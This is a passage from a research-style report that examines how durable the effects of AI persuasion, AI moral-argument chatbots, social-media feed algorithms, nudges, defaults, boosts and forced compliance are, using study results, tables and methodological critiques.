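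The myth experiment offers some independent support, because it measured the same people twice after the conversation. The AI correction kept 81% of its effect after 10 days and 57% after 60 days. If it had continued to lose 19% every 10 days, only 28% would have remained after 60 days, so the fading slowed, at least for beliefs about psychology. Part of that slowing may come from the control group, whose belief in the myths fell fastest in the first 10 days.

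There are also good reasons to doubt that the political experiments are comparable. The 2025 follow-up was of conversations with GPT-4o, which argued in a variety of styles. The 2026 experiments used several newer models, all instructed to supply information, and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes rather than nine. They covered ten issues, and participants could return for several sessions. Any of these differences could have made the later effects more durable. The people who answer a survey after ten months may also differ from those who answer after one.

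Still, both experiments measured the political opinions of UK adults on similar scales, and if opinion changes fade at a constant rate, the differences between the experiments would have to double the share that survives each month. Together with the myth experiment, this makes slower fading over time the more likely explanation for most of the gap. Slowing can't explain the conspiracy study, where almost none of the change seems to have faded in two months, so the subject, or the way the AI addressed each person's own reasons, probably matters as well. Researchers would have to follow one group of people at one, three, six and twelve months to establish how the rate of fading changes.

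### Thinking it through

The elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, is an influential explanation of why some changes of opinion last. Elaboration means thinking carefully about the arguments in a message. People who do this change their minds by what the model calls the central route. People who lack the time, ability or interest may instead take the peripheral route, relying on cues such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are. The model predicts that changes made with little thought will fade sooner.

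One person might stop eating meat after checking an argument about animal suffering against their existing beliefs and finding no exceptions to it. Another might stop because they were impressed that the assistant had an answer to everything. Both could give the same answers to a questionnaire on the evening of the conversation, but the model predicts that the second person is more likely to be eating meat again a few months later.

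Costello and colleagues interpret their results as central-route persuasion. The AI mostly offered evidence and alternative explanations, and the effect lasted and spread to other conspiracy theories, as one would expect if people had thought seriously about what they read. This interpretation is plausible but partly circular, because if the main evidence of careful thought is that the change lasted, careful thought can't independently explain why it lasted. The researchers acknowledge that they could not confirm the psychological process, since each conversation mixed arguments with social cues.

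The 2026 experiments allow a rough comparison between faster and slower persuasion. AI replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers reasoned that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to question its claims or think of counterarguments. If so, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human one. However, the share of the initial effect that lasted was at least as large for AI as for humans.

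This is only weak evidence against the model. The retained shares were too uncertain to rule out somewhat faster fading for AI, and nobody directly measured how hard participants were thinking. Faster replies may not mean less thought, since someone who receives a long reply can reread it before answering, and someone waiting a minute and a half for a debater may be looking at another browser tab. Participants also said they learned more from the AI at full speed than from a slowed-down version. The follow-up does count against the simple assumption that AI persuasion must be shallow, and therefore brief, because it is fast.

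### The number of factual claims

AI's immediate advantage seems to come largely from how much information it can put into a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, telling the AI to provide facts and evidence was the most successful of eight strategies. It changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that led the AI to make more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim.

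Hackenburg and colleagues tested this further in 2026 by limiting an AI to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how understood they felt also fell, but only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

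Each additional claim probably persuades less than the one before. At 0.30 points per claim, removing 25 claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by 4.2. The restriction also made the messages shorter and slower, so it does not isolate the effect of making fewer claims. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, so the persuasion does not depend on people becoming better informed.

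The researchers give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people, and how long the change should last depends on which is right. Each claim might add a little weight, in which case the effect should fade as people forget the details. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, who could remember it long after forgetting the rest. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which would be a peripheral cue whose effect should fade quickly.

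The existing follow-ups can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by giving one group 30 claims, a second group only the claim each person finds most convincing, and a control group none, then asking everyone months later what they think and which arguments they remember. If the effect of one well-chosen argument lasts as long as the effect of 30, the food assistant's most lasting influence may come from finding the one fact about meat that a person can't stop thinking about.

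## Whether AI conversations change moral values for longer than a session

An AI system can change someone's opinion of a housing policy without changing what they value. Suppose the food assistant persuades a person that it is wrong to keep hens in small cages, and they still think so two weeks later. They may now give more weight to animal suffering in general, or they may have changed their mind only about hens. To find out which, someone would have to ask them about a case the assistant never mentioned, such as testing cosmetics on rabbits.

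Psychologists expect values to be harder to change than opinions, so the follow-up studies of political attitudes can't show whether AI also changes values. Two research teams tested this more directly in April 2026, and both report changes that lasted two weeks.

### How stable values are in adults

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) surveyed the same 1,599 Dutch people seven times over 12 years. Participants rated ideals such as equality, family security and an exciting life, which the researchers grouped into nine values. The researchers then compared the order of each person's values at the start and end of the study. The average correlation was 0.61, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The order was least stable among the youngest generation, who were in their teens and twenties when the study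 began (0.48).

Leijen and colleagues also checked whether people who cared more than others about a particular value still did so later. The correlation between earlier and later answers averaged 0.53 from one survey to the next and 0.44 over the full 12 years. If real changes in people's values over a year or two had lowered the correlation to 0.53, it should have been close to zero after 12 years. Much of the apparent change therefore probably comes from imprecise questionnaires.

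Lake, Bardi and colleagues followed 2,875 Australian adults for two years and found that the values people considered most important tended to change least (*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, 2024). Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues found in German surveys that adults' values keep developing, though more slowly than in youth (*Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, 2023).

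People's answers to particular moral questions can change within a week, even when nobody tries to persuade them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. Each dilemma asked whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. About half the ratings changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Only about a sixth of the changes came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas. Both AI experiments relied on answers to questions like these.

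### Separating duties from consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would move towards the moral outlook of the AI they talked to. They used different instructions to create two versions of the AI model GPT-4o. One argued from duties, as deontologists do, holding that some acts are wrong even if they would do more good than harm. The other argued from consequences, as utilitarians do, holding that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome.

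Someone may reject a harmful act because they feel strongly about causing harm, or because they care little about the people it would save. Counting how often people approve of such acts can't distinguish between these reasons. Process dissociation compares responses to pairs of dilemmas to measure aversion to causing harm separately from concern for the people saved.

*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) includes an example from earlier research in which a mother carrying a child falls in front of a car that can't stop in time. In one version, the driver can save them only by swerving into an old woman. A person who refuses to cause harm will reject swerving, while a person who judges by the outcome will accept it. In the other version, swerving would hit a group of children, so both will reject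 it.

The method assumes that a person judges by the outcome with probability U. When they don't, they reject the harmful act with probability D. This gives two equations:

rejection rate when both inclinations favour rejection = U + (1 − U) × D

rejection rate when the inclinations conflict = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, the utilitarian score. Dividing the second rejection rate by 1 − U gives D, the deontological score.

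For example, someone who rejects nine of ten harmful acts when the inclinations agree and six of ten when they conflict has a U of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a D of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. If they later reject nine when the inclinations agree but only three when they conflict, U doubles to 0.6 while D falls only to 0.75. Under this method, most of the change counts as greater concern for outcomes.

These scores describe patterns in people's answers. Ludwig and colleagues point out that a person can score highly on either without holding the corresponding moral philosophy. The deontological score may reflect a principle, an emotional aversion to causing harm, or both.

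### Two weeks after discussing the dilemmas

Lyu and colleagues first asked participants to judge 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, participants discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions of the model, chosen at random, and judged it again immediately afterwards. Two weeks after that, they judged the same 20 dilemmas alone. The 124 people in the final analysis each exchanged about 49 messages with the AI.

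The average scores, on a standardised scale, were:

| Score | Version of the AI | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Duties | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Consequences | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Duties | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The researchers measured the gap between the groups with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. The gap in deontological scores fell from 0.90 straight after the conversations to 0.53 two weeks later, so about 59% of it remained. The gap in utilitarian scores fell from 0.98 to 0.73, so about 74% remained.

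In Lyu and colleagues' study, the deontological score of the group that heard about duties fell by 0.23, which was statistically significant, and the utilitarian score of the group that heard about consequences fell by 0.16, which was not. The researchers conclude that the deontological change faded while the utilitarian one stayed stable. But the two falls are similar in size, and to establish a difference the researchers would have had to test whether one was larger than the other.

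Both groups in the experiment discussed the same dilemmas with the same model, so the difference between them is good evidence that the content of the arguments mattered. But no group talked to the AI about something else, so the researchers can't tell how much of each group's change came from the arguments and how much from judging the dilemmas a second time.

Reusing the dilemmas is a bigger problem. Participants had discussed all 20 with an AI that consistently favoured one kind of answer, and some may have remembered the answers they settled on when they were tested again two weeks later. The researchers chose the two-week interval partly to reduce the effect of memory, and they interpret the lasting change as a sign of internalisation. But they included no new dilemmas to test whether participants would apply the same outlook elsewhere.

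### Effects on views about policy

Lyu and colleagues' second experiment came closer to testing this. They assigned 274 Americans to discuss the dilemmas with one of the two versions of the AI or to judge them alone. People who heard arguments based on duties had higher deontological scores (d = 0.77) and lower utilitarian scores (d = −0.75) than people who judged the dilemmas alone. Those who heard arguments based on consequences had higher utilitarian scores than the same comparison group (d = 0.67), with no clear difference in deontological scores. Both versions therefore had an immediate effect, although simply discussing the dilemmas could have caused part of it.

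Participants then rated 11 policies that the AI had not discussed, including legal abortion, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The researchers calculated an indirect effect for each policy, which combines the AI's effect on a person's moral score with the relationship between that score and their opinion of the policy. The version that argued from duties had a negative indirect effect, through the deontological score, on agreement with ten of the 11 policies and on willingness to vote for all 11. The largest effect, for legal abortion, was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The version that argued from consequences had no significant indirect effect through the utilitarian score.

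Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think more about duties are more reluctant to endorse a change that might be wrong. That would explain why support fell for both left-leaning and right-leaning policies. A simpler explanation is that people who had just talked through 20 dilemmas with an AI that opposed causing harm may have got used to saying no. Wording some questions so that people had to say yes to oppose a policy would help separate the two explanations.

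An indirect effect also doesn't establish that the AI changed what people thought of a policy, because the researchers randomly assigned the conversations but not the moral scores. Religious participants, for instance, may have had higher deontological scores and been more opposed to abortion whatever the AI said. The researchers measured policy views only once, in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether any effect lasted.

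### Five-minute conversations about everyday wrongs

The other experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. On a scale of 1 to 9, they rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again. The chatbot tried to change their judgement of four of the acts without revealing that aim, and chatted about neutral topics, such as cats and dogs, for the other four. Forty-seven participants rated all eight acts once more 14 to 16 days later.

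The researchers programmed the chatbot to argue for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5, for strictness when it was below 5, and for either at random when it was exactly 5. Among the 47 people who returned, ratings of the acts the chatbot defended fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and were 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 of them had also heard it argue for strictness, and their ratings of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and were 4.67 two weeks later.

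The researchers report that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but neither increase was statistically significant. Ratings of the acts the chatbot defended fell another 0.17 points after the conversation, and so did ratings of the acts it never discussed.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. The researchers infer that participants did not realise it was meant to influence them, but people can recognise an attempt to persuade them and still find it no more convincing than a neutral conversation. The researchers could have asked participants directly whether they thought the chatbot was meant to change their judgement.

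### Whether the ratings would have changed anyway

The direction in which the chatbot argued depended on the first rating, so regression to the mean would produce the same pattern as successful persuasion. Averaging the ratings of the undiscussed acts is a poor control for this, because high ratings drifting down and low ones drifting up can cancel out.

The researchers therefore split the undiscussed acts into those rated above 5 and those below. Over five minutes, ratings of the discussed acts changed significantly, but ratings of the undiscussed acts didn't in either group. This is reasonable evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect. But people can easily remember a number they gave five minutes ago, so regression to the mean may not appear until later.

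The follow-up compared ratings given straight after the conversation with ratings given two weeks later. Ratings of undiscussed acts that had started high fell significantly (p = 0.005), which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. Ratings of the acts that the chatbot had defended did not fall significantly further. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted independently of regression, but the result suggests that the gap between the two sets of ratings, and so the chatbot's effect, was shrinking.

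The check had to compare discussed acts with undiscussed acts that had similar first ratings, to see how much the ratings in each group had changed by the follow-up. The researchers don't report that comparison.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The undiscussed acts started with an average of 5.58. If ratings two weeks apart correlated at 0.66, as they did over about a week in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the acts that started at 7.48 should later average:

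5.58 + 0.66 × (7.48 − 5.58) = 6.83

The actual average was 6.81. The same calculation accounts for about half of the rise in the low ratings. These figures are only illustrative, because the correlation comes from different people judging different cases. With a correlation of 0.8, regression to the mean would explain a little over half of the shift towards leniency. The check therefore supports an immediate effect, but not the claim that it lasted two weeks.

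### Values or answers to particular cases

Even if the shifts in Hong Kong did last, they would not show that the participants' values had changed, because the experiment measured attitudes to particular acts. The chatbot often pushed the same person towards leniency about one act and strictness about another, depending only on their first ratings. A person might therefore become more forgiving of nepotism and less forgiving of rudeness without changing any general standard. Participants' views on punishment changed less consistently, and the overall effect on punishment had disappeared after two weeks.

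Lyu and colleagues' results come closer to showing a change in values, because the AI pushed each person consistently in one direction and the scores summarise answers to 20 varied dilemmas. The lasting gap between the groups is good evidence that AI can change moral judgements for two weeks. It is weaker evidence that AI can change values, because every follow-up question concerned a dilemma participants had already discussed.

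No independent replication of either experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, followed people for 18 weeks but measured attitudes to free trade and legal kidney markets. A GPT-3.5 chatbot used utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative arguments. All four types changed attitudes at first, but only the narrative arguments still had an effect after seven weeks. Across all four types combined, some change remained at 18 weeks. Moral arguments can therefore have lasting effects on policy attitudes, but this doesn't show that the values behind those attitudes changed.

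A better test could randomly assign meat eaters to an assistant that argues for giving animal suffering more weight, one that argues for giving it less, or one that talks about something unrelated. Assigning the direction at random would keep regression to the mean from being mistaken for persuasion. The researchers would then ask about cases the assistant had not discussed, such as animal testing, and give participants a general values questionnaire like the one in the Dutch study. If people changed their minds only about farming, their answers to the new questions should stay the same.

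The follow-ups should continue for at least a year, preferably in surveys that participants don't connect with the experiment. If the gap between two groups had shrunk to a d of 0.2 by then, the researchers would need about 400 people still answering in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than six times as many as in either of Lyu and colleagues' two-week groups.

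## What remains after a feed, a default or another nudge is removed

An AI system can influence people without arguing with them. The algorithm behind a social media feed selects and orders the posts a person sees. It works partly like a nudge, because people can scroll past any post, and partly like persuasion, because many of the posts argue for something. To find out whether the effects of such an influence last, researchers have to switch it off and see whether people go back to their earlier views and behaviour.

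### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 active US users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so some had to switch and others did not.

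At the end, the four groups gave these answers:

| Answer | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities typical of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

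Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved all three answers to the right. It also moved an index combining every question about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. This small shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

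The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other). University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. In this report's terms, the algorithm changed attitudes, but the experiment did not measure whether it changed values.

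Switching the algorithm off did not move people back. The index changed by only 0.02 standard deviations, towards the right. The two groups that started on the algorithm included almost 3,800 people, enough to detect a full reversal. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a leftward shift as large as the original rightward one.

After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm also gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along, as one would expect if the algorithm shifts people's opinions fairly quickly and those opinions then remain stable.

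### How the feed outlasts the algorithm

Gauthier and his co-authors explain the difference by whom people followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts from political activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of the chronological one, while posts from news outlets made up 11.3% and 26.7%. Conservative posts were also more common in the algorithmic feed, at 17.1% compared with 14.6%.

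People then followed some of the accounts the algorithm had shown them. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The algorithm had no significant effect on whether people followed liberal accounts.

The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so following a new account changes that feed too. The researchers compared the chronological feeds the two groups would have seen with the algorithm off. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher for people who had switched to the algorithm. This estimate comes from the minority who installed the extension, so its exact size is uncertain.

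Someone who turns the algorithm off after several months therefore doesn't get their old feed back, because they keep reading the activists they chose to follow. Their new opinions may last only as long as the exposure does, like Bob's belief in conspiracy theories in Carroll and colleagues' model, but that exposure now comes from their own list of accounts.

Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, which weakens this explanation. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that the effects persist even after users return to a chronological feed, but the researchers inferred this by comparing two different groups of people. Those who started on the chronological feed had deliberately changed the default, so they may care more about controlling what they read and may react more strongly to a new feed. The asymmetry remained when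 the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, education and race, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits.

Researchers could test this more directly by switching the algorithm on for people who use the chronological feed, switching it off after seven weeks, and then, with the users' permission, removing the newly followed accounts for a random half of the users. If opinions moved back only in that half, the accounts were sustaining the change. If opinions moved back in neither half, people probably held them independently of what they were reading.

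### Why the Meta experiments could not detect this

Earlier research seemed to show that feed algorithms have no political effect. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

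All the participants were already using the algorithm when the experiment began. If it had influenced their opinions and the accounts they followed, switching it off would not necessarily undo either. A lasting effect would therefore have produced the same result as no effect.

The X experiment makes a lasting effect more plausible, but it can't show that Facebook's algorithm had one. X and Facebook have different owners and promote different content, and X's algorithm in 2023 favoured one side of politics. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that political polarisation fell when researchers in 2018 had people stop using Facebook altogether. Leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm, so this result fits their explanation, but it also changes how people spend their time and where they get their news.

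### Home energy reports

It is easier to say what was removed when a letter stops than when a feed does, because a feed contains thousands of messages. Home energy reports, produced by the company Opower, are letters that compare a household's electricity use with that of its neighbours and offer tips for saving energy. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) found that, among households that had received the reports for two years, the energy savings faded by only 10 to 20% a year after the reports stopped. At first, people cut their electricity use when a report arrived and then increased it again, but these swings became smaller as the reports continued.

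The savings lasted far longer than the changes in political opinion in the 2025 persuasion experiments, but they were only around 2% of a household's electricity use.

*Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026) compared studies that told people how their behaviour measured up to other people's. A year after the comparisons stopped, 65% of the effect on energy and water use remained on average. For voting, giving to charity, saving money and complying with rules such as tax laws, only 4% remained.

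The 4% may be too low. When a study had not measured the effect a full year after the nudge ended, the researchers estimated it by assuming it faded at a constant rate. If fading slows over time, as the persuasion experiments suggest, this method underestimates the remaining effect. But this error is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 4% and 65%, so something about saving energy and water probably makes the effect last.

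### Habit, surroundings or belief

Suppose the food app stops opening on plant-based meals and goes back to showing meat first, but one user keeps ordering vegetarian food. There are three likely reasons, and each calls for a different test:

| What keeps the behaviour going | What it looks like in the food app | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | The user orders the usual lentil curry without thinking about it | See what they order in an unfamiliar place |
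| Altered surroundings | The user's list of saved dishes is now mostly vegetarian | Clear the list, or give the same list to someone else |
| Altered belief | The user has found that they like lentils, or has come to think that eating meat is wrong | Ask them, and look at choices the default never affected |

A person's beliefs can change without their values changing. Someone who discovers that lentil curry tastes good may care no more about animals than before.

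### Houses whose residents moved away

Brandon and colleagues separated the effect of surroundings from the other two. They used data from 38 experiments, run between 2008 and 2013, in which Opower sent energy reports to randomly chosen customers of 21 US energy companies. When a resident moved out, the reports to that home stopped, but the researchers could still see the home's electricity use. Any saving that remained under the next resident, who had not received the reports there, must have come from something left in the house.

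Among the 139,908 homes in this part of the study, the reports cut electricity use by 2.1% before the move. After it, the homes that had received reports still used 1.1% less than those that hadn't. About 52% of the saving therefore stayed with the house, with a margin of error from about 26% to 78%.

The researchers think the first residents had bought things like efficient light bulbs and draught-proofing for doors and windows. They never observed these purchases, but the pattern of savings supports the idea. Homes with electric heating, where stopping a draught saves electricity, kept a larger saving after the move. Rented homes kept no detectable saving, perhaps because tenants have less freedom to install things and less time to recover the cost. The evidence from rented homes is weaker, because their difference from owner-occupied homes narrowly missed statistical significance (p =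 0.07).

Another possibility, that people who already used little electricity were drawn to the homes that had received reports, seems unlikely because buyers rarely had access to the previous resident's energy use. Only 274 of the homes were in places that required sellers to disclose energy bills.

Repetition also seems to have mattered, since homes that had received three or fewer reports showed no sign of a saving after the resident moved. A single report may prompt someone to turn off the lights for a week but not to buy energy-saving equipment.

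Brandon and colleagues attribute the remaining 48% of the saving to habits and skills that the first residents took with them. But they calculated this share by subtraction, so it includes anything else that left with the residents, such as a new conviction that wasting energy is wrong. Their data identified homes rather than people, so they could not measure how much of the saving continued at the residents' new addresses. Even that measurement would not have separated habit from conviction, because a habit of turning off lights and a belief in saving energy can produce the same electricity bill.

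The saving that stayed in the house is easier to interpret. The first resident may have bought more efficient bulbs out of concern for the environment, but the bulbs save electricity whether or not the next resident shares that concern. About half of this unusually durable effect could therefore have persisted without a lasting change in anyone's values.

### Oat milk by default

Unlike an energy report, a default requires no action from people who go along with it. Major-Smith, Borne and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a Default Nudge Intervention on Plant-Based Milk Consumption*, tested a default at a university café in Plymouth, England. For two weeks, baristas made drinks with oat milk unless customers asked for something else. The café then returned to dairy for two weeks before repeating the oat default. A second café on the site kept dairy as the default throughout.

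These are the shares of drinks that contained plant-based milk:

| Café | Dairy default | Oat default | Dairy default again | Oat default again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main café | 16.6% | 51.9% | 23.0% | 46.0% |
| Comparison café | 15.0% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 14.4% |

The oat default raised the share by 35.3 percentage points. Most of that increase disappeared as soon as the café switched back, leaving 6.4 points, or about 18%. Adjusting for the small drop at the comparison café raises the portion that remained to about 24%.

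Habit probably doesn't explain the part of the effect that remained. While oat milk was the default, customers got it by saying nothing, and the same habit got them dairy once dairy was the default again. Anyone who wanted oat milk then had to ask. The extra customers who asked had probably tried oat milk and liked it, or had come to think it was the better choice. Signs in the café explained that the change was for environmental reasons, so the default came with a little persuasion, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

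The researchers recorded the drinks sold but not who bought them. The main café sold about 200 drinks on a weekday, so a rise of 6.4 points is about 13 extra drinks a day. A dozen or so regulars who changed their usual order could account for the whole rise. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether they kept to the change.

Customers may also have learned how to avoid the default. Its effect was about a third smaller the second time the café introduced it. Major-Smith and colleagues suggest that asking for dairy had become easy, partly because the baristas had at first pointed people to the signs saying they could. Some of the food app's users might discover a curry they liked and others might learn where to find the burgers, but most would probably go back to ordering whatever appeared first.

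### Nudges compared with boosts

A boost is an intervention that teaches people a skill or helps them understand a choice, so that they can decide better on their own. For example, the food app could teach its users to cook three vegetarian dinners. In theory, boosts should last longer than nudges because people keep the skill after the lessons end.

Behavioral Scientist's *Building the Behavior Change Toolkit* describes a test of this idea on three hospital wards, where researchers measured how often staff followed hand-cleaning rules. One ward received a nudge, one received a boost meant to improve staff's understanding of infection risks, and one received neither. Compliance rose to almost 90% with the nudge and 77% with the boost. A week after the researchers removed both, it had fallen to 75% on the nudge ward but was 80% on the boost ward. The control ward stayed between 55% and 61%.

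About half of the nudge's effect disappeared within a week, while the boost's effect did not fade at all. This comparison makes the boost look better than it was, because the nudge had a much larger effect to begin with and the two wards were only about 5 percentage points apart a week after removal. Compliance on the three wards ranged from 44% to 57% before the study, so ordinary differences between wards could easily explain a gap of that size. Because each treatment was tested on only one ward, a change on that ward, such as a new head nurse, could also explain it.

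A boost may also fail to teach anything, or change behaviour for some other reason. Paunov and Grüne-Yanoff, in *Boosting vs. nudging sustainable energy consumption*, designed a randomised trial in student housing that could check for this. One group received a boost in the form of regular energy-saving tips, which they opened through codes on stickers around the home. Another group received a savings goal and a graph comparing their energy use with other students'. The researchers measured consumption, recorded how often students looked up the tips, and tested their knowledge at the end. If the boost works by teaching, the students who received it should use less energy and also know more about how to save it.

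A boost may work perfectly without changing a person's values. Someone can learn to make a good lentil curry and still prefer beef. The skill removes one obstacle to giving up meat, but the person still needs a reason to give it up.

### Nudges that an AI system adjusts to each person

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers moved them up or down. This changed affective polarisation, whereas Gauthier and colleagues had detected no such effect from X's own algorithm. A ranking aimed at one feeling may be able to shift it even when a general-purpose algorithm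 does not.

Reordering the posts in a feed may have a less lasting effect than introducing people to new accounts. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about why the effect of X's algorithm lasted, a reranked feed should lose much of its influence once the original order returns, unless people have followed or unfollowed accounts in the meantime. Researchers could test this by restoring the original order and measuring people's feelings again several months later.

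AI systems that learn from past behaviour make a nudge harder to remove. Suppose the food app recommends dishes based on each user's past orders. After six months with a plant-based default, a user's history is mostly vegetarian. If the company then removes the default, the app will still recommend mostly vegetarian dishes, and each new vegetarian order will reinforce those recommendations. The user may appear to have changed for good when the app is still nudging them. To tell the difference, the company would have to delete those six months of order history for a random half of its users and see whether they went back to meat.

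## What enforced behaviour does to people's values

Suppose that, instead of changing a default, the food app rejects every order containing meat for a year and then lifts the block. Kelman's account of compliance implies that users will go straight back to meat, because the block changed only what they could buy. The opposite prediction is that a year without meat will change what they think of it, because people come to approve of whatever they have to do anyway.

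Leon Festinger's cognitive dissonance theory, published in 1957, allows for both outcomes, depending on how much pressure it took to change the behaviour.

### Pressure that is only just strong enough

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, consider a person who believes one thing but says the opposite under pressure. The belief and the statement clash, and the discomfort of that clash (dissonance) gives the person a motive to bring the two into line. They can't take back the statement, but they can change the belief. A large reward or a serious threat weakens this motive, because it explains why the person said something they did not believe. The strength of the dissonance depends on this ratio:

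D ÷ (D + C)

D is the weight of everything that clashes with what the person did, and C is the weight of everything that justifies it.

Suppose a user's love of steak gives D a weight of 6. If the app adds a £1 surcharge to steak and the user stops ordering it, the surcharge might give C a weight of 2, making the ratio 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. A £20 surcharge might give C a weight of 18, which lowers the ratio to 0.25. A user who gave up steak over £20 can blame the price and go on loving steak, but one who gave it up over £1 has a weaker excuse and may conclude that they never liked it much. Attitudes should therefore change most when the pressure is just enough to change behaviour. With any less pressure, the user keeps ordering steak and has nothing to explain.

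Festinger and Carlsmith tested this on male students at Stanford, who spent an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then claimed that an assistant had not turned up, and offered some students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. A control group got no such request. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked them to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

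| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Control | −0.45 |
| Paid $20 | −0.05 |
| Paid $1 | +1.35 |

The students who received less money changed their opinion more, as the theory predicted. To check whether these students had argued harder and so convinced themselves, the researchers secretly recorded the conversations and had two people rate them without knowing how much each student was paid. If anything, the $20 group was slightly more persuasive.

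The evidence is still thin. Each group contained only 20 students after the researchers discarded 11 others, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some exclusions were reasonable, since five of these students had guessed the payment was the real point of the experiment. But two in the $1 group had told the waiting participant the tasks were boring, which suggests they had not changed their minds. If all 11 had given the same average rating as the control group, the gap between the two paid groups would have been 1.0 points rather than 1.4.

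### The forbidden toy

Threats are closer to enforcement than payments are. The textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* describes an experiment with only 22 children, all about four years old. A researcher told them not to play with an attractive toy, threatened each child either mildly or harshly, and left them alone with it. Neither group touched the toy. Afterwards, the mildly threatened children liked the toy less than they had at the start, and less than the harshly threatened children did.

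In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, Freedman (1965) forbade children to play with a very desirable toy, under either a mild or a severe threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, the children who had obeyed got another chance to play with the toy, this time with no threat. The dissonance account predicts that more of the severely threatened children would now play with it, because fear had been reason enough to leave it alone the first time. The textbook chapter reports that the effect of the mild threat lasted several weeks.

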